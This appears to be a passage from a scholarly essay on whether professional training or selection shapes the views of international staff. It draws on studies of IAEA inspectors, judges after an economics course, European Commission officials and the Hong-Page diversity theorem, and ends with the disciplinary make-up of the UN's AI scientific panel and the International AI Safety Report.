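Environmental sampling had already worked in Iraq, where particles from Tarmiya contradicted the government's claim that the plant had no nuclear purpose. Satellite images became much easier to obtain at the end of 1999, when companies began selling pictures detailed enough to show objects about a metre across.

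The IAEA relies on analysts as well as inspectors to use all this information. According to Weichselbraun's 2016 dissertation, the analysts' expertise includes languages and knowledge of particular subjects as well as technical skill. They work with inspectors in groups that evaluate each country.

Most inspectors are still physicists, chemists or engineers, and the IAEA has used training to try to change how they think. In 2001 recruits took a ten-week introductory course. *Training the IAEA International Safeguards Inspectorate* (Vidaurre-Henry, Lichliter and Killeen, 2001) described it as a way to bring people with different backgrounds to a common level of knowledge. Later courses added interviewing and observation, and taught inspectors to look for signs of hidden activity.

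Habits at the IAEA changed more slowly than the rules. Bytchkov and Carlson write that the old culture of checking one facility at a time still predominated in the early 2000s, a decade after the discoveries in Iraq. Professional training could explain this, but so could the IAEA's own procedures, since the agency did not name its approach to evaluating whole countries until 2004.

### Inspectors and analysts

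Weichselbraun observed that inspectors and analysts reasoned differently. As engineers, inspectors were used to deducing results from known rules or generalizing from measurements. Analysts more often looked for the explanation that best fitted scattered clues. Inspectors also complained about having to identify every plausible way a country might get material for a bomb. This was a huge task for countries with large nuclear industries, and some inspectors thought a computer should do it.

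Weichselbraun found that most of the engineers accepted that they could never prove the absence of a secret program, and that they were generally more comfortable with this than the diplomats were. Some of the strongest objections to the analysts came from member states, which viewed the analysts' work with "deep suspicion". The analysts' methods resembled those of national intelligence services, and governments could not check the results as easily as they could check an account of uranium.

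There is little evidence on whether the analysts changed the IAEA's conclusions. The agency doesn't show governments its plans for inspecting each country, and Bytchkov and Carlson complain that outsiders can't judge the quality of the evaluation groups' work. Findlay thinks nobody can know what today's staff assume without surveying them.

The best-known success of the newer methods came in March 2003, when the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived Iraqi nuclear weapons program. This finding was correct, contrary to the claims of the governments that went to war. Baute credited a technically strong team of varied nationalities, which was under less pressure than national analysts to support one government's policy. But the team had also just spent more than three months inspecting sites in Iraq, after nearly four years in which nobody could, and that probably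 mattered more than its mix of skills.

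## Whether training changes decisions or only selects people

After 1991 the IAEA gave its inspectors new courses to change how they thought, but there is little evidence on whether this changed their conclusions. Research on the IMF has a similar gap, because its mission chiefs may have chosen universities that suited their existing views. To separate training from selection, researchers need to compare people's decisions before and after training, but most international officials finish their degrees before they make any official decisions. The best evidence comes from American federal judges, many of whom took a short economics course mid-career.

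### Two weeks of economics for judges

The Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges ran from 1976 to 1998. Henry Manne organized it with substantial funding from corporations and pro-business foundations. He was influential in the law and economics movement, which applies economic reasoning to legal questions. Judges spent two weeks at a beachside hotel with all expenses paid, and could bring their families. By 1990 about 40 percent of federal judges had attended, including many appointed by Democratic presidents.

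The lectures covered supply and demand, property rights, contracts, monopoly, regulation and basic statistics. The teachers included Milton Friedman and the more liberal Paul Samuelson, but George Priest, who taught there regularly, said that a liberal economist teaching supply and demand is "hardly dangerous".

A judge who uses economic reasoning can reach a different answer from one who uses traditional legal reasoning. Judges had long justified prison as retribution or as a way to reform criminals, while economists ask whether a penalty deters crime. If a thief gains $1,000 and the police catch one thief in ten, the penalty has to cost the thief more than $10,000 before theft stops paying on average. Law and economics scholars also stressed the unintended costs of regulation, especially labor and environmental rules.

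Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, studied how judges' decisions changed after the course. They compared judges who all attended, but in different years. Judges who never attended were not a suitable comparison group, because they already differed from those who did and the two groups' decisions were changing at different rates.

Suppose two judges sit on the same appeals court, and one takes the course in 1980 and the other in 1986. If the first starts voting against regulators more often after 1980 and the second does not, the course is a likely reason. Ash and colleagues estimated a model of this form:

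decision = judge effect + court-and-year effect + γ × (1 after the course, 0 before) + error

The first two terms work like the country and year effects in the model of IMF loan conditions. They remove permanent differences between judges and anything that affected a whole court in a particular year. Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so judges on the same court in the same year should get similar cases. γ is the average change after the course, net of these effects.

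The method still fails if judges sign up just as their views are changing. The organizers reduced this risk by admitting judges in the order they applied. From 1977 until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places, so a judge who suddenly took an interest in free markets might have had to wait for a later session.

### What changed in the courtroom

Ash and colleagues scored appeals court opinions by how closely their wording resembled a list of law and economics terms, such as "externalities" and "transaction costs". In the years after the course, judges' scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations. The rise was about 0.5 before 1987, when the ideas were newer. Judges did not use more statistical language, so they seem to have learned economists' concepts more than their methods.

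Judges also became 16 to 17 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labor agencies and the Environmental Protection Agency. In about a million trial court criminal cases from 1992 to 2003, the study found that judges became about 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The increase was 8 points for non-drug crimes and 4 points for drug crimes, though the latter was not statistically significant. Ash and colleagues connect this difference to teachers such as Friedman, who wanted to legalize drugs, but the difference may be due to chance.

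Judges were already voting against the agencies more often in the three years before they attended. This trend disappeared in several alternative versions of the analysis, but Ash and colleagues accept that some judges may have signed up because they were already becoming more conservative. The findings on both language and agency votes disappear when the analysis gives more weight to courts and years with more cases.

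The sentencing data begin in 1992, after the years when the course was oversubscribed. Judges who attended in this later period could more easily choose when to go, so this result lacks the best safeguard against selection. The course covered little criminal law. Judges may have applied its general ideas to sentencing, or something else may have made them stricter.

It is also hard to separate the effect of the lectures from the effect of what followed them. Manne's center mailed judges further material and invited them to other events, and the course may have introduced them to conservative legal networks. The method is poor at measuring lasting effects, because the comparison group is judges who have not yet attended, and they eventually do. It also can't show how judges who never wanted to attend would have responded.

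Despite these doubts, a training effect seems more likely than not, because judges' language, votes and sentencing all changed soon after the course. The size of the effect is much less certain. Ash and colleagues calculate that the course could account for a tenth of the rise in conservative voting on appeals courts between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s, but this figure relies on an imprecise estimate from a small sample of cases.

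It is unclear whether trained judges influenced their colleagues. In an earlier draft, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2017) reported that judges who worked with course graduates also began to use more economics language. In the later version, they found little evidence of this effect.

Ash and colleagues cite two studies of other officials that also found effects. Azgad-Tromer and Talley found that utility regulators set prices closer to standard financial theory after a finance course. Hjort and colleagues told randomly chosen Brazilian mayors about the results of policy experiments, and the mayors changed their beliefs and their policies. Because the mayors were chosen at random, selection can't explain the change, but learning one research result is much less than learning a profession's way of thinking.

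### Economics students

Most research on whether studying economics changes people has focused on whether it makes them selfish. Etzioni (2016), in *How Learning Economics Makes You Antisocial*, describes one of the first experiments, by Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames. Players divided tokens between a private account and a public fund. The group earned most if everyone contributed to the fund, but each player could earn more by keeping their tokens while the others contributed.

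Researchers often cite this experiment as evidence that economics students are more self-interested than others. But selfish people may be more likely to choose economics, as Conversable Economist's *Maybe Studying Economics Does Not Make You Selfish* (2024) points out. A course might also change students' survey answers by making them more willing to admit to selfishness, without changing how they behave.

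Quartz's *Economics is making us greedier* reports a study of more than 28,000 Swiss students that supports the selection explanation. Among economics students, 62 percent gave money at least once to help students in need, compared with 69 percent of other students. Among new students who had not yet attended a lecture, 71 percent of economics students gave, compared with 75 percent of others. More than half of the seven-point gap therefore existed before any teaching. The other three points could reflect training or differences between year groups.

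Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2019), in *Does Economics Make you Selfish?*, studied the effect of four semester-long intermediate microeconomics courses on students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Girardi, in *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*, reported no significant effect on the students' preferences or policy views. However, students usually take an introductory course first, which may already have affected them.

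Other studies found that teaching does change people. Ifcher and Zarghamee found that even a brief economics lesson made people behave more selfishly in experiments, though a change measured soon after a lesson may not last. Cantoni and colleagues found that a new school curriculum in China made students more skeptical of free markets, as the government had intended. The government introduced the curriculum at different times in different places, and students had little say over when it reached them, so this is fairly good evidence that ordinary schooling can change economic beliefs.

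Girardi's finding about policy views is more relevant to an international secretariat than the finding about selfishness, because an IMF economist could give half her salary to charity and still believe that capital controls waste savings. The finding about policy views is evidence against a large effect from one extra semester of economics. The study of judges is also relevant, because their course taught them a way to decide cases and the researchers measured its effect on those decisions.

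### Years inside the European Commission

People could also acquire their views at work. The European Commission, which drafts European Union laws, is a good place to test this because its staff rules require loyalty to Europe over any national government. Hooghe (2005), in *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization*, analyzed questionnaires from 105 senior Commission officials in 1996 and 93 in 2002. She scored their support for giving European institutions power over national governments from 1 to 7.

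Each additional year at the Commission was associated with an increase in support of only 0.014 points, which was not statistically significant. Having studied abroad made no significant difference either. Officials from countries with strong regional governments, such as Germany and Belgium, were much more supportive. The model predicts a score of 5.7 for officials from countries near the top of the range for regional government strength and 3.8 for those from countries near the bottom. Hooghe suggests that people who grow up with power divided between levels of government find it natural to add another level.

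She also found that former national civil servants were less supportive of European power, but this result was significant only at the lenient 15 percent level, compared with 1 percent for the effect of regional government.

Years of service mattered more for the 78 officials who joined before they were 30. Their support rose by 0.077 points a year, or one point in about 13 years. Hooghe thinks younger recruits have fewer earlier experiences to compete with what they learn at work. But skeptics who joined young may have left before the survey, which would produce the same pattern.

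Murdoch, Kassim and colleagues (2018), in *Do International Institutions Matter?*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing the same people's answers in 2008 and 2014. Because the surveys were anonymous, the researchers matched 165 officials by details such as age, nationality, education, department and year of entry. Most people's views changed little. On a five-point scale, officials in departments that the Commission had not reorganized moved 0.16 points toward European power, while those in reorganized departments moved 0.16 points away from it.

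Murdoch and colleagues conclude that the Commission shapes its officials' values and that reorganizations interrupt the process. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but this interpretation is open to doubt. Many officials regarded the breakup of their departments as hostile, and people who are angry with their employer may not want it to become the government of Europe. The officials had also served for more than ten years on average, so the study could have missed changes in their first few years.

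Selection at the Commission is harder to measure. About a quarter of the senior officials Hooghe interviewed said they had joined because they believed in European integration. In a 2008 survey of 1,901 staff, 72 percent gave commitment to Europe as a reason for joining (Hooghe 2012, in *The European Commission in the 21st Century*). The share was 80 percent among those who wanted a powerful Commission and 57 percent among those who preferred to leave governments in charge. This looks like selection, although people may remember their motives differently after years in the job.

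Using the same survey, Hooghe (2010) found in *Images of Europe* that nationality explained officials' views of the Commission's role much better than professional background did. This suggests that professional training does not explain everything a secretariat does. But the question was how much power national governments should keep, and a degree in economics or engineering has little bearing on that. Profession might matter more for views on capital controls or the airborne spread of a virus.

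### From judges to international staff

The study of judges shows that experienced professionals with secure jobs can change their decisions after a two-week course. A secretariat resembles this case most closely when it retrains existing staff, as the IAEA did. A doctorate taken before recruitment lasts about five years, so it could have a much larger effect, but students and departments choose each other, so differences between graduates may partly reflect selection. Scaling up the effect of the judges' course would not give a reliable estimate of the effect of a doctorate.

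Many of the judges were also lawyers meeting economics for the first time. Their language changed more before 1987, which suggests that unfamiliar ideas have more effect, so an IMF economist would probably change less after another economics course. A judge also has life tenure and can put new ideas straight into an opinion. An IMF economist's draft goes through other departments and management, who may take them out.

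The Commission results suggest that what people learn before joining an organization can stay with them through many years of working there. Lang and colleagues similarly found that IMF mission chiefs' leanings hardly change over their careers. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a secretariat can't rely on work experience to correct beliefs that its recruits already share. Secretariats that hire people in their twenties may have more influence over those recruits.

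### Predicting policy and changing it

The cause of a shared belief usually matters little for predicting policy. Suppose 70 percent of the economists who apply to a secretariat want to remove capital controls, compared with 40 percent of the lawyers. If the secretariat hires 100 economists who are typical of those applicants, about 70 will favor removing controls, whether they acquired that view in graduate school or went there because they already held it.

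The cause does matter for a prediction if graduate schools change what they teach, because a training effect would then change the views of new recruits and a selection effect would not. It matters much more to someone trying to change the views of those 70 economists, since retraining them would work only if training changes beliefs. Paying skeptics of free markets to take the usual economics doctorate would help only if the doctorate does not change their beliefs. Hiring some of the lawyers would add different views in either case, unless their new colleagues persuaded them. The Commission evidence suggests that such persuasion would be slow, at least for people hired after 30.

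## Widening the mix of staff, and the case for keeping it narrow

A secretariat that hires lawyers to work beside its economists gains other views but works more slowly. Economists with similar doctorates can write "fiscal multiplier" in a draft without explaining it, while a mixed team has to define the term and may then argue about whether the multiplier is the right thing to estimate. The WHO's consultation on the word "airborne", which included engineers and physicists, took more than two years and still didn't settle which precautions hospitals should take.

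A mixed staff could also make an organization less consistent. A government that borrows from the IMF can reasonably expect roughly the same terms as a similar country received. Mission chiefs already differ in the number of conditions they set, although nearly all are economists. If some were lawyers or sociologists, a borrower's terms might depend even more on which mission chief it was assigned.

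Shared methods also make work easier to check. One macroeconomist can rerun another's debt forecast and find the error, which a historian probably couldn't do. But colleagues who share a method rarely catch mistakes in the method itself, as opposed to mistakes in applying it.

Finally, strict professional requirements give a personnel office a reason to turn down a minister's unqualified friend. Governments value staff posts for the influence they bring, and a vague requirement such as "relevant experience" would let them argue for almost anyone. But the protection is limited, because a government can usually find a loyal candidate with the right doctorate.

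### Why managers overvalue agreement

These advantages are real, but managers are likely to overestimate them. Van den Steen's *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* presents an economic model of why people in the same firm think alike. When results depend on making the right decisions, people prefer colleagues who share their beliefs, because they expect such colleagues to decide correctly. Colleagues' beliefs then converge further as they learn from the same experiences. Shared beliefs benefit the firm by reducing "agency problems", which arise when one person acts on behalf of another who would have acted differently.

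Suppose a department head is 80 percent sure that countries should free capital flows quickly. Two equally able people apply for a job, and only one agrees with the head. The head would give that candidate an 80 percent chance of being right and the other a 20 percent chance. An outsider who thinks the policy is as likely to be wrong as right would give each a 50 percent chance, and would see only smoother office operations as a reason to hire the like-minded candidate.

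This is roughly why Van den Steen concludes that, from an outsider's perspective, firms on average invest too much in homogeneity. The outsider may be wrong. If the department head has good evidence for the 80 percent, hiring people who agree is sensible. The model concerns firms, which lose money when their shared beliefs are badly mistaken. A secretariat gets weaker feedback, so it could probably keep hiring like-minded people for longer.

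### The diversity theorem

Lu Hong and Scott Page made the best-known mathematical argument for mixed teams in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They argued that a team drawn at random from a pool of capable people can outperform a team of the best individual performers, because the best performers tend to approach problems in similar ways and get stuck at the same points.

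This example, adapted from Romaniega's critique of the argument, *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), shows how this can happen. Four plans are worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. Ana, Ben and Carla each take a plan and either improve it or leave it alone.

| Value of the starting plan | After Ana | After Ben | After Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
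| 50 | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 75 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 75 | 68.75 | 68.75 |

Ana is the best of the three. Two people exactly like her would still average 75, because both would get stuck on the 50-point plan. Ben and Carla are each worse than Ana, but if they take turns improving the same plan, they average 81.25. Ana and Ben together always reach 100.

Hong and Page's theorem generalizes this under the following conditions:

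- Everyone values every possible answer in the same way. One answer is best, and no two answers tie.
- Nobody ever makes an answer worse, and nobody can improve on their own result by trying again.
- Each person sometimes fails to find the best answer, and one person has the highest average score.
- Whenever an answer falls short of the best, someone in the pool can improve it.
- People take turns working on the same answer until nobody can improve it.
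- The pool contains unlimited copies of each person.

If all these conditions hold, then with probability one there are numbers N and N₁ such that N₁ people drawn at random do better together than the N₁ best individual performers out of N people drawn from the same pool.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objected that this conclusion does little more than restate the conditions. In her illustration, an employer picks a team from a pool of six people by throwing a die 50 times, copying anyone whose number comes up more than once. The chance that all six people appear is more than 99.9 percent, and the conditions guarantee that all six together find the best answer. To pick a second team, the employer throws the die 10,000 times and keeps the 50 best performers. These will almost certainly be 50 copies of the best person, who sometimes fails. The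 random team therefore wins, but no real employer can hire 50 copies of an applicant. The theorem does not cover teams that include only some of the pool, which are the only kind a secretariat can hire.

Thompson also showed that the theorem was false as Hong and Page first stated it, because they had left out the condition about ties. Page replied in 2015, and this error was easy to fix. Another defender, Kuehn, argued in 2017 that Thompson's remaining points did little to undermine how political theorists use the result. Grim, Singer and colleagues recount these replies in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019) and add that Hong and Page's main evidence was a computer simulation, not the theorem.

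Grim and colleagues repeated the simulation. They gave each of 2,000 points on a ring a random height from 1 to 100, and had simulated searchers look for high points. Each searcher could take steps of three different lengths, between 1 and 12, and moved whenever a step led somewhere higher. Team members searched in turn, each starting where the last one stopped. Teams of the nine best searchers reached an average height of 92.5, while teams of nine random searchers reached 94.8. The random team scored higher in 97.6 percent of 1,000 trials.

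Thompson had found a similar result but attributed it to randomness, which often improves computer algorithms. Teams she built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the typical random team. But that measure treats a searcher with steps of 1, 2 and 3 as completely different from one with steps of 3, 1 and 2. Grim and colleagues instead built teams that covered as many step lengths as possible, and these clearly beat the random teams. This answers her objection well, since the teams with the widest range of methods did best and were not chosen at random.

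Grim and colleagues also identified a more serious weakness in the simulation. On a completely random ring, the best searchers are just lucky and do no better than anyone else on the next ring, whereas real experts can solve new problems of the same kind. When the researchers gave neighboring points similar heights, skill did carry over. Teams of the best searchers then began to win, but only narrowly, scoring 0.760 against 0.756 for random teams in one such setting. Random teams regained the lead when searchers had a much wider choice of step lengths. Romaniega goes further, arguing that ability clearly matters more than diversity under realistic assumptions. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes win but that these models can't reliably show when.

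The theorem therefore gives only weak support to any particular hiring policy. Its first condition is that everyone values answers in the same way, and secretariats often don't meet it. The World Bank's lawyers and economists disagreed about human rights partly because they wanted different things, so a change that one profession saw as an improvement could make a draft worse in the other's view. The theorem also requires staff to accept each other's improvements, but before 2008 the IMF's macroeconomists largely ignored the financial specialists already on its staff.

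The calculation of how shared errors add up is a better argument for mixing professions, at least for forecasts. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports earlier research finding that diversity mattered more than individual ability when groups estimated a quantity, while ability tended to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems. Adding staff from a second profession should therefore help more with predicting a country's growth than with measuring its plutonium.

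Hiring different people is not enough in either case. *Synergy from diversity* (van Knippenberg, Nishii and Dwertmann, 2020), a review of research on diverse teams, concluded that managers must take specific steps to make teams combine their members' information. It recommended supporting these steps with leadership and formal checks on whether managers carry them out.

### Quotas for countries, not professions

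The oldest rules on the mix of staff concern nationality. Under Article 101 of the UN Charter, efficiency, competence and integrity are the main considerations in hiring, and the UN should also recruit from as many parts of the world as possible. The IMF has targets for women and for people from underrepresented regions.

All these rules apply to hiring, and a secretariat can satisfy them by recruiting members of its dominant profession from more places. Dutt's early figures on contributors to IMF reports suggest that this has happened, since the contributors' doctorates were more concentrated in the United States and Britain than their earlier degrees. Geographic rules may still change a staff's views on some subjects. In the European Commission, nationality explained officials' opinions about the Commission's role much better than profession did.

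Recruiting more women may also change what an organization does, even if its staff still have the same professional training. If Heinzel, Weaver and Jorgensen are right about the World Bank's gender policies, hiring women economists would help with those policies but would not change the influence of economics.

Mirko Heinzel's 2022 article on World Bank projects concerns staff's knowledge of particular countries and sectors, which is different from having a degree. An economist who has spent ten years in Nepal knows things that a newly arrived economist does not, and a secretariat can get more of this knowledge by leaving people in their posts for longer. But long postings also make it easier for staff to adopt the local government's view.

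A target for professions would change the staff's mix of training more directly, but slowly. Suppose 6 percent of an all-economist staff leave each year, and the secretariat fills half of all vacancies with people from other fields. After ten years, the newcomers would make up only about 23 percent of the staff, assuming they leave at the same rate as everyone else. They would also need promotion to have much influence. If senior economists judge them by the standards of economics, those who argue most like economists will tend to rise. A secretariat could avoid some of this by giving specialists their own senior posts and letting people from their field help judge their work.

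### What staff learn from a posting

Organizations can also broaden the outlook of people they already employ. In *Climate Cascades*, Clark and Zucker studied how climate change entered the IMF's surveillance reports, which staff write after routine visits to member countries. The number of countries whose reports discussed it grew almost fivefold between 2010 and 2018, although the Fund's most powerful members disagreed about climate policy.

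Clark and Zucker thought IMF staff had learned about climate change in countries where the damage was obvious. One official described to them a visit to a small island state in 2001, where a financial regulator told him that the bridge they were standing on, a few feet above the sea, was the island's highest point. The official became one of the first staff members to write about climate risks in an IMF report.

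To test this more widely, Clark and Zucker traced the careers of 73 officials, mostly resident representatives, whose reports mentioned climate change at some point between 2000 and 2018. They counted the storms, droughts, wildfires and extreme temperatures in each country during an official's posting, then compared that official's reports before and after these disasters. This controls for fixed differences in how much officials care about the climate. An increase of one standard deviation, or about eight disasters, made an official three to four percentage points more likely to have begun discussing climate change.

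The effect on later postings was larger. When a country received a representative who had discussed climate change elsewhere, its report became 10 to 14 percentage points more likely to mention the subject. Only 16 percent of all reports mentioned it between 2010 and 2018. The estimate comes from comparing reports on the same country in different years, so lasting differences in countries' exposure to disasters can't explain it.

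Pressure from above doesn't seem to explain the results either. They held when Clark and Zucker accounted for who was managing director and for the climate policies of the six largest shareholders. Officials who had mentioned climate change were no more likely to experience disasters in their next posting, which is some evidence against selection.

The study can't separate what officials saw for themselves from what local politicians and activists told them. It also leaves out representatives who never mentioned climate change, so it can't show how often representatives learn nothing from a posting. Even when representatives did mention climate change, that doesn't show that they changed their advice.

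Rotation can affect what evidence staff accept within a few years, because it doesn't require new recruits. But the World Bank's survey found that staff in country offices understood poor people's beliefs no better than staff in Washington did. A likely reason for the difference is that economists can easily fit a hurricane into their existing methods, since it destroys buildings and reduces output. IMF staff justified their interest in the climate by calling it "macro-critical", or important to a country's growth or financial stability. Effects that don't show up in growth or stability, such as the loss of a language when people leave an island, will still be hard to get into a report.

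### Consultants

Hiring consultants is the quickest way to bring in other skills, and many organizations now rely on them heavily. By 2015 the World Bank was spending about half as much on consultants as on staff, according to *Contracting Development* (Seabrooke and Sending 2019). The IMF's ratio was between 20 and 30 percent. In 2012 and 2013, people who were not regular staff made up about 75 percent of the workforce at the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and just over half at the WHO.

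In 25 interviews and three focus groups with another 24 people, staff told Seabrooke and Sending that consultants rarely want to "rock the boat" because they hope for another contract. Consultants therefore tend to recommend mainstream policies, and they take what they have learned with them when they leave. Many aren't outsiders, either. One UNDP employee estimated that 90 percent of the agency's consultants had worked in the UN system before.

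These complaints come largely from permanent staff, who may see consultants as competitors, and Seabrooke and Sending did not compare the two groups' advice. But the incentive is plausible, because a consultant whose next job depends on a department head has even more reason than a junior economist to agree with that person.

Powerful governments can also use consultants to influence policy. Prominent member states asked the IMF to use consultants with recent market experience in its program for assessing countries' financial systems, because they assumed that IMF economists lacked it. The program adopted principles that strongly reflected the American and British preference for "light-touch" regulation. The outside experts increasingly came from senior advisory roles in the public and private sectors, and Seabrooke and Sending describe these experts and powerful member states as jointly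 pushing for this approach. Hiring people with more varied careers therefore did not guarantee that they would challenge what powerful members wanted.

The WHO is a better example of outsiders changing an organization's doctrine. After Gro Harlem Brundtland became director-general in 1998, she used consultants to develop an economic case for spending on health. A commission under the economist Jeffrey Sachs introduced new ways to measure and justify such spending. The WHO, which had treated health mainly as an end in itself, began to present it as good economic policy too. Its health specialists absorbed the new arguments fairly successfully, using them to raise money while still focusing on infectious diseases that affect the poor. But Brundtland strongly supported the change, and most consultants don't have that kind of support from an organization's leader. The change also brought in only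 economists, the profession the WHO needed for dealing with finance ministries. Two decades later, its advisers on COVID-19 still included few people who understood how particles move through air.

### Evaluators and dissenters

An independent evaluation office challenges staff from outside. The IMF's office can read confidential documents and publish criticism that staff dislike, and much of what outsiders know about the Fund's mistakes comes from its reports. It has less power to change staff's minds. In 2022, critics were still repeating its 2005 complaint about one-sided advice on capital flows, and staff disputed its 2011 diagnosis of groupthink.

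Evaluators can also share the training of the people they evaluate. An economist is well placed to find errors in the Fund's models but may not ask whether a model was the right tool. Seabrooke and Sending found that many organizations now hire consultants to judge their programs, and these evaluators may want another contract. A panel that includes at least one person from another field, on a fixed term and with no prospect of further work, would avoid both problems.

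Formal channels for dissent let officials send an objection past their immediate superiors. They can help when a manager is suppressing a view that others would take seriously, but they can't remove the risk to an official's career if everyone knows who objected. They also don't ensure that anyone will act on the objection. Raghuram Rajan gave his 2005 warning from the prominent post of chief economist, and it still had little effect.

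A dissent channel would work better if someone had to answer the objections. For example, management could be required to give the Executive Board a written reply to each serious objection, including what evidence would change management's mind. Staff could still dismiss an objection by the usual standards of their profession, but the Board would at least see what they had dismissed and why. The anonymous reviewers suggested in the World Bank's 2015 report could object more safely, but they would do little to counter the effects of shared training if they were all economists.

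## Who staffs the international bodies that assess AI

The two main international groups assessing AI at the end of 2026 are the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the team that writes the International AI Safety Report. Both review other people's research and publish reports, but neither can set loan conditions, as IMF staff do, or inspect a site, as the IAEA does. Their members are mostly experts with jobs elsewhere, supported by a small staff, so the two groups resemble the WHO's advisory groups more than the IMF's secretariat.

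### How the UN chose its panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* asked for experts in "AI and related fields" to serve unpaid for three years, which probably favored people whose university or company would keep paying them. Secretary-General António Guterres said in his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), its digital technologies office and UNESCO had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. He proposed 40, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

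According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the selection took account of expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and regional and gender balance. No country could have more than two members. The panel held its first meeting online on 3 March and elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Ressa won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online.

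### Three-quarters from computing

The counts below come from the members' biographies on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page. Each person counts once under each heading. Field is the subject of a degree or an earlier profession if the biography gives one, and otherwise the subject of the person's current work. Employer is the first current employer named. Region is the UN regional group of the country listed beside the person's name, with Israel and Türkiye in the Western group.

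| | Category | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Computing and AI | 30 |
| | AI, with no discipline given | 2 |
| | Physics | 2 |
| | Philosophy, journalism or children's rights | 3 |
| | Medicine | 1 |
| | Economics | 1 |
| | AI governance | 1 |
| Employer | University | 26 |
| | Company | 7 |
| | Research institute, public body or non-profit | 5 |
| | Not stated | 2 |
| Region | Western Europe and others | 15 |
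| | Asia-Pacific | 10 |
| | Africa | 8 |
| | Latin America and Caribbean | 4 |
| | Eastern Europe | 3 |

At least 30 of the 40 members work in computing. Field of work is a looser measure than the degrees researchers counted at the IMF, because most of the biographies don't say what the person studied. The 30 also include specialists in fields other than machine learning, such as human–computer interaction, data visualization and optimization algorithms, and some of them may never have trained a large AI model.

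The UN did much better on the kinds of balance it could easily count. Nineteen of the members are women, although the panel's report cites an estimate that 88 percent of leading AI researchers are men. The regional balance partly reflects members' nationalities rather than where they work. Seven members work mainly for American universities or companies in the United States, but only two are listed as American. Four of the eight members from African countries are professors in Europe or North America. Dutt found something similar among contributors to IMF reports.

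Some members also belong to the same professional networks. ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers, announced that four of its researchers were on the panel (ELLIS, 2026).

### What the panel wrote about

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) divided its findings into seven domains. The table shows roughly how many pages each domain received and which members from outside computing work in a field that clearly matches it.

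| Domain | Pages | Matching members from outside computing |
|---|---|---|
| AI science and its likely course | 4 | None needed |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | 2 | A physician and two physicists |
| The economy | 1.5 | An economist |
| Security, systems and the environment | 2.5 | None |
| Human rights, information and democracy | 3 | A journalist |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | 2 | A philosopher and a children's rights researcher |
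| Management, governance and reliability | 3 | An AI governance specialist |

A panel drawn mostly from computing thus gave most of its space to subjects that other professions study. It covered both human rights and child safety, which is evidence against a simple prediction that computer scientists would leave them out. The economy received the least space and the panel has one economist, but the differences in space between domains mean little because a single large chart can add half a page.

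Some computing researchers also know a good deal about other subjects. Joëlle Barral works on healthcare at Google DeepMind, and Aleksandra Korolova's post at Princeton is partly in public affairs. But no biography mentions training in law, although the panel discusses liability, privacy and human rights treaties. The panel doesn't say who drafted which domain, so outsiders can't tell whether the few specialists wrote the passages on their own subjects or mostly commented on a computer scientist's draft.

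The most obvious omission is military AI. The panel left it out because the General Assembly's resolution limits the panel to non-military uses, not because of its members' professional training.

### The staff behind the panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI names 21 members of its secretariat, a group of UN employees separate from the panel. Nine, including the coordinator, Amandeep Singh Gill, come from the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Three from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing. The other nine were rapporteurs from UNESCO, ITU, the UN human rights office, the industrial development agency and the peacekeeping department.

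The report doesn't give the rapporteurs' degrees, so readers can't use it to count their disciplines. Their employers are more varied than the panel's membership suggests, and two of them work on human rights. But employers are a poor guide to training, since an engineer can work at the human rights office.

Their influence is also hard to judge. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work but gives "substantive support" when the panel asks for it. The three drafters answer to the panel for the content. But the panel's forty experts were unpaid and had three months to produce a report, so they probably relied quite heavily on whoever was writing the draft.

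Governments wanted to limit this influence. Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, wrote in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that they were unwilling to make the digital technologies office the secretariat and preferred to draw on several UN agencies. The office now coordinates a secretariat that includes both its own staff and staff from other agencies.

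### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park. The British government commissioned the 2026 edition, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 33 writers besides the chair. Of these, 18 are affiliated with universities or academic research institutes and 12 with think tanks and other research organizations, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. Two are independent, and one works for a British government research agency. None is listed as working for a company that develops leading AI models, although several such companies reviewed drafts.

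Affiliations are an even weaker guide to training than the UN's biographies. Someone at Oxford or the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace could be a computer scientist, a lawyer or a philosopher. The 24 senior advisers include the economist Daron Acemoglu as well as leading computer scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The secretariat's 14 named members are also listed without their backgrounds. Nine are from the UK AI Security Institute and five are from Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded.

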